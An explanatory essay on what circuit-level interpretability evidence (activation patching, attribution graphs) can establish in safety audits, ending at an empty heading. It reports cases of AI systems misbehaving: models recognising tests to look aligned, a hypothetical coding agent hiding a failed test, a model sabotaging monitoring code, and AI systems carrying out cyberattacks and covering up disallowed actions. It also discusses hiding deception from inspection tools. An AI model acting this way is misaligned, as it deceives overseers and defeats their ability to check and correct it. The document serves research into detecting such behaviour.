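# What circuit-level localization evidence can establish for safety auditing

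## Circuits, attribution graphs and the claims an audit makes

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain what a neural network computes by examining its internal parts as well as its answers. Much of their work concerns circuits. A circuit is a set of model components, and the connections between them, that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name or refusing a request for malware. Localization means identifying which internal components a behaviour depends on.

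Circuit-level evidence interests safety auditors because some of the worst properties a model could have may not show in its answers. A model that misleads its overseers only under certain conditions may give the same answers as an honest one throughout a test. Examining the model's internals offers another source of evidence, but its value depends on how researchers produce it. The two main techniques, activation patching and attribution graphs, both hold some things fixed and discard others.

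### Inside a transformer

Almost every large language model is a transformer, a neural network that takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs one token at a time. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes transformers in terms of the residual stream, a vector (a long list of numbers) that the model keeps at each position in the text. The vector starts as a representation of the token at that position, and each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it.

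A layer has two blocks. One is the attention block, which moves information between positions using several attention heads in parallel. For the current position, a head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one. These weights, called the attention pattern, are positive, sum to one, and determine where the head copies information from. The head then multiplies the vector at each of those positions by a fixed matrix, which determines what information it copies, and adds the weighted sum of the results to the current position's residual stream.

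The second block, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix and passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function to get the neurons' activations. It then multiplies the activations by another matrix and adds the product to the stream. Each neuron works roughly as a pattern detector, adding more of its own output vector to the stream the better the input fits its pattern. Before each block, the model also normalises the vector, which includes dividing it by a measure of its spread.

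After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a final function turns the logits into probabilities. Because every block only adds to the stream, each logit is a sum, with one term for each attention head, one for each MLP layer and one for the starting vector. These terms make it easy to see which components directly raised the logit for "Paris". Finding out why a component raised it is much harder, because the component's input depends on everything before it.

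Most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. This makes them hard to interpret individually, although Ferrando and colleagues point out that the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives some reason to expect single neurons to mean something. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the usual suspected cause, superposition, in *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic. A model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons. For example, two neurons span a plane, and three directions fit into a plane at 120 degrees to one another, so two neurons can represent three concepts. But each neuron then takes part in at least two of the three, so nobody could identify a concept from one neuron alone. The overlap does little harm as long as the concepts seldom occur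 together.

### Activation patching

Researchers can test whether a component matters without knowing what it represents. Activation patching does this by replacing an internal activation with one from another input, or with a fixed value, and measuring the effect on the output. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set it out as three runs of the model:

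1. Run the model on a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save the internal activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the activation of one component with the value saved from the clean run.

If the model answers "Paris" again in the third run, the overwritten component carried information needed for that answer. Researchers then repeat the third run for each component they want to test.

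Zhang and Nanda recommend measuring the effect by the difference between two logits, here "Paris" minus "Rome". Suppose the difference is +4 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and +0.5 in the patched run. Patching closes 3.5 of the 7-point gap, so the component scores 0.5 on a scale where 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery.

Activation patching can identify different components depending on the direction of the swap. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish denoising from noising. Denoising puts clean activations into a corrupted run to test whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising puts corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether the original activations were necessary. If an answer needs both component A and component B, restoring only one fails because the other is still corrupted, so a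 researcher who only restores components one at a time will miss both. Corrupting either one breaks the answer, so noising detects them. If either component is enough, corrupting one alone changes nothing because the other still supplies the answer, but restoring either one brings the answer back.

Real models have such redundancy. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which are attention heads that contribute little until a researcher disables the head that normally does the job. In one study they cite, the backup heads compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. Disabling a component that the behaviour normally relies on can therefore make it look about a third as important as it is.

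The choice of corrupted prompt determines what the experiment can find. Swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre locates the parts of the model that process the landmark, while swapping English for Italian locates the parts that process the prompt's language and may miss those that recall cities. The method of corruption also affects the results. When Zhang and Nanda studied how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, adding random noise to the subject of the sentence produced a peak in the middle layers two to five times as high as swapping in another subject did. They suspect that the noise puts the model into states it never reaches on ordinary text.

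### From patches to a circuit

To find a circuit, researchers apply the same test to connections. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, a procedure that automates the search. The user represents the model as a graph of components and connections (edges), picks a task with a score, and sets a threshold. ACDC goes through the components, replaces the activation passing along each edge, and removes the edge if the score changes by less than the threshold. It then repeats this on the components that remain. Running the model once for each edge takes a lot of compute, so later methods estimate each edge's effect on the score from gradients.

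Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, provide a recent worked case. They wanted the circuit by which a model favours a living or a lifeless noun at the end of a sentence. "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for someone like an engineer; "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for something like a storm. Their score is the average logit of several hundred nouns for people minus the average logit of several hundred nouns for things. They ranked the edges by estimated effect on 500 prompt pairs, then took the top-ranked edges, patched their clean activations into a run on the corrupted prompt, and left everything else corrupted. How well did those edges alone restore the clean behaviour? The measure is faithfulness:

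faithfulness = (patched − corrupt) / (clean − corrupt)

Each term is the task score in the run of that name. With invented values of 2.0 for clean, −1.5 for corrupt and 1.5 for patched, the result is 3.0 / 3.5, or about 0.86. Punzo and colleagues averaged this over all the test pairs and raised the number of edges until faithfulness reached 85%. Qwen 3 4B needed 1.74% of its edges, while the three other models needed between 7% and 13%. The circuits are clearly more than noise, because random sets of edges of the same size scored 86 to 94 points lower, and repeating the search on three different samples of prompts gave largely the same edges.

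These circuits also cover only a selected set of prompts. Punzo and colleagues followed common practice and kept only the pairs on which each model already succeeded, a little under half in every case. Faithfulness also has weaknesses as a measure. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) found that it sometimes favours the worse of two circuits of equal size, and *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) reports a circuit that scored 0.956 on faithfulness but reproduced only 15.2% of the model's errors.

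A list of edges also shows an auditor only where a computation runs, not what it computes. In the animacy circuits, the most important components were mostly whole MLP layers, notably the first, and each of these layers does thousands of things. To learn what passes through a layer, researchers need units that are smaller than layers and easier to interpret than neurons.

### How researchers build an attribution graph

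An attribution graph is a diagram, for one prompt, of how such units influence one another and the output. The method of Ameisen and colleagues has become the standard one, and it starts with a transcoder. This is an auxiliary network that researchers train to imitate a model's MLP layers, using a very large number of features of which only a few are active at a time. A feature is a learned unit that tends to be active for a recognisable concept. In the cross-layer version, a feature takes its input at one layer and can write to the output of that layer and every later one. If x(l) is the residual stream at layer l, the features at that layer have activations

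a(l) = JumpReLU(E(l) · x(l))

where E(l) is a learned encoder matrix and JumpReLU keeps a value if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The imitation of the MLP output at layer l adds up what all the features so far write to it:

ŷ(l) = D(1→l) · a(1) + D(2→l) · a(2) + … + D(l→l) · a(l)

where the D are learned decoder matrices. Training reduces the squared difference between ŷ(l) and the true MLP output while penalising activity, so that few features are active at once. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, the largest transcoder had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Researchers label a feature by looking at passages of text that activate it and at the tokens it makes more likely.

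Replacing the MLP neurons with these features gives a replacement model, which by itself is a rough copy of the original. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on half of the test prompts, after Ameisen and colleagues had removed the easiest cases. So for each prompt they study, they add back the difference between the true MLP output and the features' approximation of it, at every layer and position. These corrections, which appear in the graph as error nodes, make the outputs match exactly by construction, but nobody can interpret them. The share of the computation that passes through them varies from prompt to prompt.

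The next step is to freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators at the values they took on this prompt. Otherwise, one feature's contribution can depend on which other features are present, so its edge has no single weight. Suppose two features write 3 and 4 to different coordinates of a vector, and the model normalises the vector by dividing it by its length, which is 5. The results are 0.6 and 0.8. If the 4 is removed, the length drops to 3 and the remaining coordinate rises from 0.6 to 1, although the feature behind it has not changed. If the denominator is frozen at 5, the 3 contributes 0.6 with or without the other feature.

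Attention raises the same difficulty. A head's attention weights depend on the vectors at both positions, so a stronger feature could change which positions the head takes information from. Once the weights are held constant, the head only multiplies the vector by a number and a fixed matrix. The remaining nonlinearity is in the MLPs, and the transcoder handles it because each feature's output enters the graph as a separate source.

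After that, everything between one feature and the next is multiplication by constants and addition. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

Aₛₜ = aₛ × wₛₜ

where aₛ is the activation of the source and wₛₜ is the effective weight, which adds up all the direct routes from s to t, through the residual stream and through the frozen attention heads. The input to the target, before its threshold, is the sum of the edges coming in. Say a feature that promotes "Austin" receives input from a Texas feature (activation 2.0, weight 0.8), a capital-city feature (activation 1.5, weight 0.6) and an error node contributing 0.3. Its input is 1.6 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.8. Remove the Texas feature and the input is 1.2. These figures are invented, but the bookkeeping in a real graph works in the same way. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, who built such graphs for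 open models with simpler transcoders that write to one layer each, stress the condition attached: the edge values are exact given the frozen quantities, and they leave out any effect that a feature has by changing the attention patterns.

A raw graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so researchers prune it. They take the absolute value of each edge weight and rescale so that the edges into each node sum to 1, which gives a matrix M. The entries of M give the influence along one-step paths, and those of M² give the influence along two-step paths. The sum M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I therefore gives the influence of each node on every other along all paths. Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of the influence in the pruned graph. This typically leaves a tenth of the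 nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. They acknowledge that the thresholds are arbitrary and were chosen to keep the graphs readable.

Dozens or hundreds of features still remain, and people sort them by hand into groups called supernodes. In one prompt about an acronym, three features responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. The three went into one group because all that mattered in that prompt was that the word begins with D. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering but found no method that covered all the groupings they needed. Sorting therefore takes judgement, and two careful people could draw somewhat different diagrams from the same graph.

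The resulting attribution graph is a hypothesis about the replacement model, and researchers treat it as one. To test it, they go back to the original model, push the features in a group up or down, and check whether later features and the output change as expected from the graph. Agreement in the earlier layers is weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers usually clamp the activations there, which guarantees the agreement. Changes in the model's output are much better evidence, because nothing in the set-up forces them to match the graph.

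### The capital of the state containing Dallas

The standard illustration comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), the companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continues with "Austin". It might get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences in its training data.

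The attribution graph contains both routes. In one, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes naming a capital. The Texas features and this group both feed into a group that promotes "Austin". In the other, positive edges connect the Dallas features directly to "Austin", bypassing the Texas features.

Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the groups one at a time in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas features and everything after them but left the capital-naming group largely unchanged, and the model output other state capitals. Suppressing the capital-naming group made the model output words that were not capitals, and both results fit the graph.

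A wrong answer after suppression is not very informative, though, because damaging part of a model can spoil its output for many reasons. So Lindsey and colleagues also tried swapping features. They traced the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and collected the features that represented California. Then they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones. The model output "Sacramento". This makes the Texas step convincing, because damage alone would be unlikely to produce the right one of fifty state capitals. Other swaps worked as well, but when the inserted features represented something other than a US state, the researchers sometimes had to use a stronger intervention to change the answer.

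Other groups have found similar results in other models. In a joint report by researchers at five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe the Texas step alongside the shortcut in Gemma-2-2B, a much weaker model. *ADAG* (2026) traced the question in Llama 3.1 8B, using an automated method to group and describe the components. Steering the group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered the probability of "Austin" to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%, whereas steering a group labelled "state name completions" left "Austin" at 96.5%.

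The simplified diagram of an attribution graph shows only a small selection of the features the method finds. For a public graph of the Dallas prompt in Gemma, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) counted 1,182 features above its influence threshold. Human curators had selected 22 of them, in five groups.

### Four claims

An auditor who has such a graph, or a few hundred of them, might want to say any of the following:

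1. This mechanism contributed to the model's answer on this prompt.
2. This mechanism drives the behaviour across many prompts.
3. No deceptive mechanism acted on this prompt.
4. The model has no deceptive mechanism at all.

A deceptive mechanism here is internal computation that leads a model to mislead its users or overseers in pursuit of some aim. A presence claim is a statement about what a mechanism did, and an absence claim is a statement that no deceptive mechanism was active on a prompt or exists in the model.

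The Dallas experiments give strong evidence of contribution on one prompt, though not of sole causation, since the shortcut also contributed. A claim of contribution needs an intervention to support it. Hanna and Ameisen point out, in discussing planning, that decoding information from a model's activations does not show that the model uses it, because classifiers trained on activations are known to pick up information that plays no part in the output. Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies "existence proofs" and report that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The Dallas finding still stands, but the method may well fail on a particular prompt that an audit has flagged.

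Generalizing from one prompt to many takes more experiments. The joint report by Lindsey and colleagues describes attribution graphs as "execution traces", which can show how a model got from Dallas to Austin but cannot directly show how it stores facts in general. Heimersheim and Nanda say that patching likewise supports no statement about behaviour outside the prompts tested. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) tested a larger set of 100 questions of the Dallas type, half about US states and half about countries. An automated pipeline found the middle step in 97 of them. Suppressing that step lowered the probability of the right answer, and amplifying it raised that probability, including on prompts that the model had got wrong. This is decent evidence of a general mechanism for questions of this form.

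Finding the same features on many prompts doesn't show that they affect the output on all of them. Hanna and Ameisen gave models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose "a" or "an" before it names the profession. They found features for the coming word ("accountant") in roughly equal numbers whether the right article was "a" or "an". Switching them off hurt performance only where the right article was "an", the less common one. On the "a" prompts, the features were active but made almost no difference. An auditor who only counted them would have greatly overestimated the mechanism's effect. Punzo and colleagues found that the animacy circuits carried over only unevenly to related tasks, which is another reason for caution.

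An auditor can show that a mechanism acted on a prompt by finding it, without explaining the rest of the graph. But to show that no deceptive mechanism acted, the auditor has to account for the error nodes, the frozen attention patterns, the pruned features, and the features whose labels are too loose to reveal what they do. Edge weights also don't show whether a mechanism is deceptive. A person or another model would have to apply that label after reading the passages that activate a feature, and a concept like "deceiving the overseer" is harder to recognise than one like "Texas".

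For three of the 100 capital questions, the pipeline reported no middle step. When people checked, they found that two of the three did have one. Most of the negative findings were therefore false, even though the researchers knew what they were looking for and had good reason to expect it. In the third case, the step was missing from the pruned graph, which doesn't establish that it was missing from the model.

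The claim that a model has no deceptive mechanism covers every prompt it could receive and every form such a mechanism could take. Confirmed deception on a single prompt would refute it. Traces that show no deception support the claim only to the extent that the method would have detected a deceptive mechanism if there were one. Lindsey and colleagues think their current method would very likely miss important safety-relevant computation. In a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, they would treat a failure to find problems as only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that the model is dangerous.

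## Why some researchers expect circuit evidence to support safety claims

One reason mechanistic interpretability exists is that researchers hope it can reassure them about AI systems, although Lindsey and colleagues would take little reassurance from a clean set of traces made with current methods. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review by more than two dozen researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and elsewhere, presents progress in the field as a route to greater assurance about how AI systems behave. Some researchers hope to examine a model's internals thoroughly enough to catch deception wherever it occurs. Others hope to find out why a model did one particular bad thing, which takes far less understanding of the model.

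### Evidence that training has not shaped

The ambitious hope for circuit evidence starts from the limits of judging a model by its behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges in *How we measure alignment* that nobody can test a model in every situation it might meet, and that models are getting better at recognising tests. Deception adds another problem, because an auditor can't take a deceptive model's answers at face value. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei (2025) compares relying on such answers to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. You might learn something from how they reply, but you wouldn't rely on it much. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he has a stake in its research, and he published the essay in April 2025, soon after the company released its attribution-graph papers.

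Amodei's alternative is to look inside the model. Developers train a model by rewarding some outputs over others. Rewarding outputs that look honest may produce an honest model or one that has learned to look honest, and more tests of the same kind may not distinguish the two. Training on outputs also changes the model's internals, but the rewards don't depend on which features are active, so training has had less chance to make the internal evidence misleading. He likens interpretability to a test set, the examples that machine learning researchers hold back during training to check what a model has learned.

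The argument also assumes, though Amodei doesn't say so, that a model that misleads people on purpose has to do some work that an honest model doesn't. It has to track at least enough of the truth to avoid stating it, and choose something else that its audience will believe. If it doesn't write this work down, it has to do it in its activations. It can choose its words, but it has no obvious way to hide a computation while still performing it. This is plausible, and it is the best reason to expect internals to be harder to fake than answers. But tools can detect a computation without anyone recognising what it does, so the reliability of the check depends on how well the internals are understood.

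Amodei also attaches two conditions. Developers should be very hesitant to train production models directly on the output of interpretability tools, since that would destroy the independence of the evidence. They should also avoid using the tools too often while adjusting one model's training, because each use leaks a little information about what the tools detect.

How much an internal scan adds to behavioural tests depends on whether both miss the same deceptive models. Suppose the tests miss half of all deceptive models and the scan misses a fifth. If the misses are independent, one deceptive model in ten passes both. But if training has caused every deceptive model that passes the tests to pass the scan too, half pass both and the scan adds nothing.

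Behavioural tests may be more informative than the terrorist comparison suggests. OpenAI studied models with high rates of "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about what an evaluator is looking for. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although the researchers had expected the opposite. Models that scored better on the test also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still somewhat useful for comparing models, even when the models were thinking about the test. This is somewhat reassuring about ordinary misconduct, but much less so about a model that is deliberately hiding something, because such a model would try to look good in both tests and real use.

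### What Amodei predicts, and by when

In his essay, Amodei says he would "bet strongly" that within 5 to 10 years, between 2030 and 2035, interpretability will be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, which he calls an "MRI for AI". Anthropic had a separate, earlier target of reaching the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei thought that AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, so on his own forecast the full diagnostic tool could come several years too late, which explains the urgency in the essay's title.

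He envisioned a check-up that would very likely find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and the weaknesses exploited by jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model past its safeguards. Developers would use it as a doctor uses a scanner, first to diagnose a problem and then to see whether the treatment is working. He expected such tests to become a key part of how Anthropic cleared its most capable models for release, but he thought it was too early for laws to require them because nobody could yet specify what a company should do.

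In "The Urgency of Interpretability", Dario Amodei writes of an MRI that would "fully reveal the inner workings" of a model. His operational promises are weaker and therefore more credible. "High probability" and "most model problems" allow for misses, so a clean result from a scanner that met the target would lower the probability of deception without ruling it out. The size of the reduction would depend on the scanner's detection rate. Suppose an auditor starts with a 10% probability that a model is deceptive, and the scanner never raises a false alarm. If it detects 90% of deceptive models, a clean scan lowers the probability to about 1.1%. If it detects 30%, a clean scan lowers it to about 7.2%. The auditor therefore needs to know the detection rate, and measuring it requires testing the scanner on models known to be deceptive.

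Amodei's April 2025 forecast extrapolates from recent progress in interpretability. A year earlier, he points out, nobody could identify millions of concepts in a model or trace its steps at all. Anthropic had since found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but he believed that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. By that estimate, the company had mapped about 3% of them. It had also found a small number of circuits by hand, out of what he expected to be millions. In a separate exercise, several teams found a flaw that colleagues had planted in a model, some of them with the help of interpretability tools. The forecast is an informed guess by someone close to the work, and the essay gives no argument that the same methods will work for the remaining 97% of concepts.

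### Explaining one failure at a time

In the same essay, Amodei also makes a smaller claim. He did not think truly compelling evidence of danger from autonomous AI existed at the time, and he expected interpretability to be the most likely source of a "smoking gun". Such evidence would only have to show that something dangerous is present in the model, so researchers would not have to map the other 97% first.

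Researchers who hold the modest view build on claims of this kind. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, gives the example of a hypothetical model that inserts a serious security flaw into important monitoring code. The developers need to know whether the model was working against them or was simply confused, and they would need a rigorous case before anyone outside the company took serious action. This is a much easier problem than certifying a whole model, because the behaviour is already known and the investigators are choosing among a few explanations.

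A circuit finding can suggest an explanation to test. Suppose a coding agent reports that all its tests passed when one had failed. It may have lost track of the failure somewhere in a long log, or it may have registered the failure and concealed it. If features for a failed test were strongly active while the agent wrote its report, that would count against the first explanation, though not conclusively, since a model can represent something without using it. If an attribution graph also showed those features feeding a group that promotes reassuring wording, investigators could suppress that group and see whether the agent then reports the failure. They could also repeat the failed result just before the agent writes its report, without changing the model's internals. An agent that had lost track of the failure should then correct its report, but one that was concealing it might not.

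The result of a successful intervention would hold regardless of what the error nodes contained, but it would show only that this group of features contributed to this false report.

Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies existence proofs in this sense, which makes partial understanding useful. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a reply to the field's critics, argues that there is very little room to deny that interpretability helps, even when the analysis is informal and ad hoc. But it also calls for methods with a clear path from analysis to improvement, and by that standard an elegant circuit that changes no decision has so far shown little value.

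### Google DeepMind gives up on complete reverse-engineering

In December 2025 Nanda's team announced that it had changed its priorities over the previous year. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains the change. Nanda says in the talk that the team's old aim was partly to reverse-engineer a model so fully that researchers could be sure it contained no deception. He now regards that as a narrow way for interpretability to have an impact.

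Part of the reason was that ambitious work had progressed less than the researchers had hoped, both in their own group and elsewhere, and near-complete reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach. Most existing techniques also worked poorly on the behaviour that had come to matter most, where large models act in complex environments and reason at length in writing before they answer. Meanwhile, models had become capable enough to show safety problems that researchers could previously only theorise about, so they could now test directly whether a technique helped with one.

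One such problem arose when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and measured a misalignment rate of 0% because the model recognised the tests. Researchers computed the difference between its activations on prompts about being tested and on prompts about talking to a real user. When they subtracted that difference while the model ran, the misalignment rate rose to roughly 8%. Nanda and colleagues considered this a good example of useful interpretability, although it involved no circuit.

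The team's own experience with sparse autoencoders supported the same conclusion. A sparse autoencoder resembles a transcoder, but it reproduces the activations at one place in the model instead of imitating what a layer computes. The team spent much of 2024 on them, at first trying to reproduce activations more accurately with fewer active features. The scores improved, but nobody could say what a given amount of remaining error meant for safety, or how small it had to be. The team learned more from testing the technique on practical tasks. For instance, its prediction that classifiers built on interpretable features would hold up better on unfamiliar data turned out to be mostly false. Simpler methods did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, but sparse autoencoders were good at finding unexpected things when researchers didn't know what to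 look for.

Nanda and colleagues think the same lessons probably apply to transcoders, which attribution graphs depend on. If so, a graph is likely to be most useful to an auditor for generating ideas early in an investigation, and it may not beat a simple probe (a small classifier trained on activations) at detecting a known kind of dishonesty.

The team answers "Maybe?" to the question of whether it has given up. In a strictly technical sense, it has given up on complete reverse-engineering, which it no longer considers necessary for making advanced AI go well. But it doesn't claim that the goal is impossible or that others should stop, and it would like reverse-engineering to be one bet among many. It grants that undirected basic research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it to do.

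The team still works with model internals, and it says one of the field's strengths is providing evidence whose errors are unrelated to those of other methods, a smaller-scale version of Amodei's argument for independence. It also recommends attribution graphs as a standard tool for anyone who already has trained cross-layer transcoders and can produce the graphs easily. But it now advises researchers to start by prompting the model, reading its written reasoning and training a probe, using more elaborate methods only when these fail. The team was surprised by how well black-box methods performed, and concluded that working with internals does not by itself make a finding more rigorous, which removes one common reason for trusting circuit evidence.

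### Anthropic shortens its horizon

Anthropic's interpretability team, which developed attribution graphs, announced its own change of priorities a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had mainly aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year, the team had moved substantially towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards studying models at other levels of abstraction. It now concentrates on monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic science.

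DeepMind's researchers had found written reasoning remarkably convenient and powerful as evidence, but Lindsey worries that it is becoming less so, because more of a model's thinking may take place without appearing in the text. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, an auditor who reads only outputs and written reasoning will see a shrinking share of what leads to an answer. This strengthens the case for looking inside models, whether or not circuits are the best way to do it.

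Lindsey's other reason is that investigators need to explain real incidents. Claude and other systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and have tried to cover up disallowed actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or which parts of its situation drove the decision. They are working with presence claims, because they already know the misbehaviour happened and are looking for its cause.

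Some of the team's newer tools interpret a model's activations without tracing a circuit. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description. They used this method in Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model's activations represented that it was being evaluated but its output didn't mention this. A description doesn't show whether the information in it affected the model's answer. The training also doesn't directly reward descriptions for being accurate about the model, so they checked their findings with other methods.

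Anthropic may still be tracing circuits despite its change of main focus, and it could still meet its 2027 target. Detecting most problems reliably may not require a complete account of the model. But the team best placed to pursue such an account has moved much of its effort to nearer-term problems, which makes it harder to justify a safety plan that depends on having one soon.

Other researchers still want to understand models fully. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* admits that this "might not even be possible" but defends the goal as a large bet that could bring large benefits. It proposes understanding small models rigorously first. Researchers would learn how to make an interpretable GPT-2 by first making a fully interpretable GPT-1, a 2018 language model that is tiny by current standards. Patterns that recur across models could also reduce the resources the methods need. Even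 methods that cannot scale to the largest models would then have been worth developing. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire is more hopeful. He argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that networks were always more legible than most of the field believed.

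## Why others doubt it can rule out deception

Neel Nanda used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards against deceptive AI. In May 2025, he explained in a personal essay why he had changed his mind. He still thought a deceptive model would probably have more trouble faking its internal computation than its answers. But he objected that people who made this argument held black-box tests to a stricter standard than interpretability, which has problems that look just as hard to solve.

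Most of Nanda's arguments count only against the claim that a deceptive mechanism is absent. Some other critics' arguments, if right, count against circuit evidence of any kind.

### Proving a negative

Nanda doubted that current lines of research would meet his standard for superintelligent systems, which he tentatively put at a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophic outcome. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders reproduce a model imperfectly, and researchers can misread the features they find. Researchers also have no independent record of what a model computes, so they judge their progress by indirect measures of varying quality. Models seem to contain a long tail of odd heuristics and half-learned special cases alongside their cleaner structure. Nanda guesses that a capability as important as deception would be in the cleaner structure, but he can't be sure. A clever model might also learn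 to arrange its computation so that researchers couldn't interpret it with these tools.

An auditor who finds no deception circuit may have missed one. Nanda asks whether she would need to understand 90% of the model, 99%, or 99.99% to rule this out, and nobody knows. Even a tiny part left unexplained could still contain one, since 0.1% of the features in Claude 3.5 Haiku's largest transcoder is 30,000 features.

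Errors in the tools also affect claims that a mechanism is present, but investigators can check those claims by intervening on the mechanism. They can't do this for a mechanism that nobody has found. Nanda is therefore more hopeful about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment, and he thinks that failing to demonstrate it tells us little.

He doesn't think black-box methods would meet his standard either, because models can recognise tests and pretend to obey. But he sees many ways to strengthen them. Developers can edit a model's written reasoning so that the model seems to have concluded it isn't being tested, or question many copies of the model separately and look for inconsistencies. He wants auditors to combine several methods, with internal evidence as one of them. Probes that need little compute could run all the time and trigger checks that need more, while sparse autoencoders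 or cross-layer transcoders might help auditors look for the unexpected.

Even a portfolio of methods would struggle to meet his standard of catching 99.9% of deceptive models. If black-box tests caught 90%, internal methods would have to catch 99% of the rest.

Nanda isn't very confident in his forecast. Large numbers of AIs doing research might one day inspect every feature in detail or find a better method, and he doesn't feel able to predict what they would achieve. But according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast, Nanda sees no path for human researchers to understand deeply and reliably what AIs are thinking.

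Critics also argue on theoretical grounds that a network's weights have enough room to hide deception that no inspection could find. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a reply to the field's critics, accepts this as basically true. But it argues that training produces only the kind of system a learning process could reach, and that such systems are unlikely to hide things as well as a cryptographer could. Similarly, nobody can verify arbitrary programs, yet people do formally verify some large, practical ones. This is a fair answer to anyone who says that absence claims are impossible in principle. It helps an auditor less with a particular model, because programmers usually write verified software with the proof in mind, and nobody trains a frontier language model that way.

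### Running only the part that people understand

One reader of Nanda's essay suggested getting around the problem by running only the part of a model that researchers understand. If they understood 99.9% of it, they could leave out the remaining 0.1%, where a deception circuit might be, without having to prove anything about it. The reader hoped that the part they kept would still be capable enough to automate research, or to oversee the original model while people worked on understanding more of it.

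Another participant agreed in principle but answered that existing explanations covered roughly 20–50% of the parts they set out to explain, and that these were tiny parts of a model. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, cites a better result, in which researchers refined their hypothesis four times and recovered 86% of the loss (a measure of how well a model predicts text) on a simple copying task in a two-layer model. Even then, they did not expect to reach hypotheses that people could fully understand.

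The percentage of loss recovered can also make an explanation look more complete than it is. A commenter under Segerie's post gave the example of curve detectors, neurons in an image classifier that respond to curved lines. The explanation of these neurons recovered about half of the loss, but the commenter estimated that this was well under 10% of the information, because early improvements in loss are much easier to get than later ones. The commenter added that a model reduced to its explained parts typically does worse than a much smaller ordinary model, even when researchers pick the parts that are easiest to explain.

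A replacement model without its error nodes roughly runs only the part of the original model's computation that the features capture. Even the best such replacement for Anthropic's 18-layer research model often predicted a different next token from the original. Understanding a computation is also harder than capturing it in features.

A participant in the same discussion also worried that parts researchers think they understand might carry unnoticed information, for instance in the exact strength of an activation, or in a feature that doesn't mean quite what its label suggests. Many heuristics that make sense individually might also combine into something nobody expected. The participant still thought the plan could help if someone made it practical. The plan would replace a claim that something is absent from the original model with a claim about a new model, but it needs far better explanations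 than anyone has produced and a stricter idea of what counts as understanding.

### A model that has no plan to deceive yet

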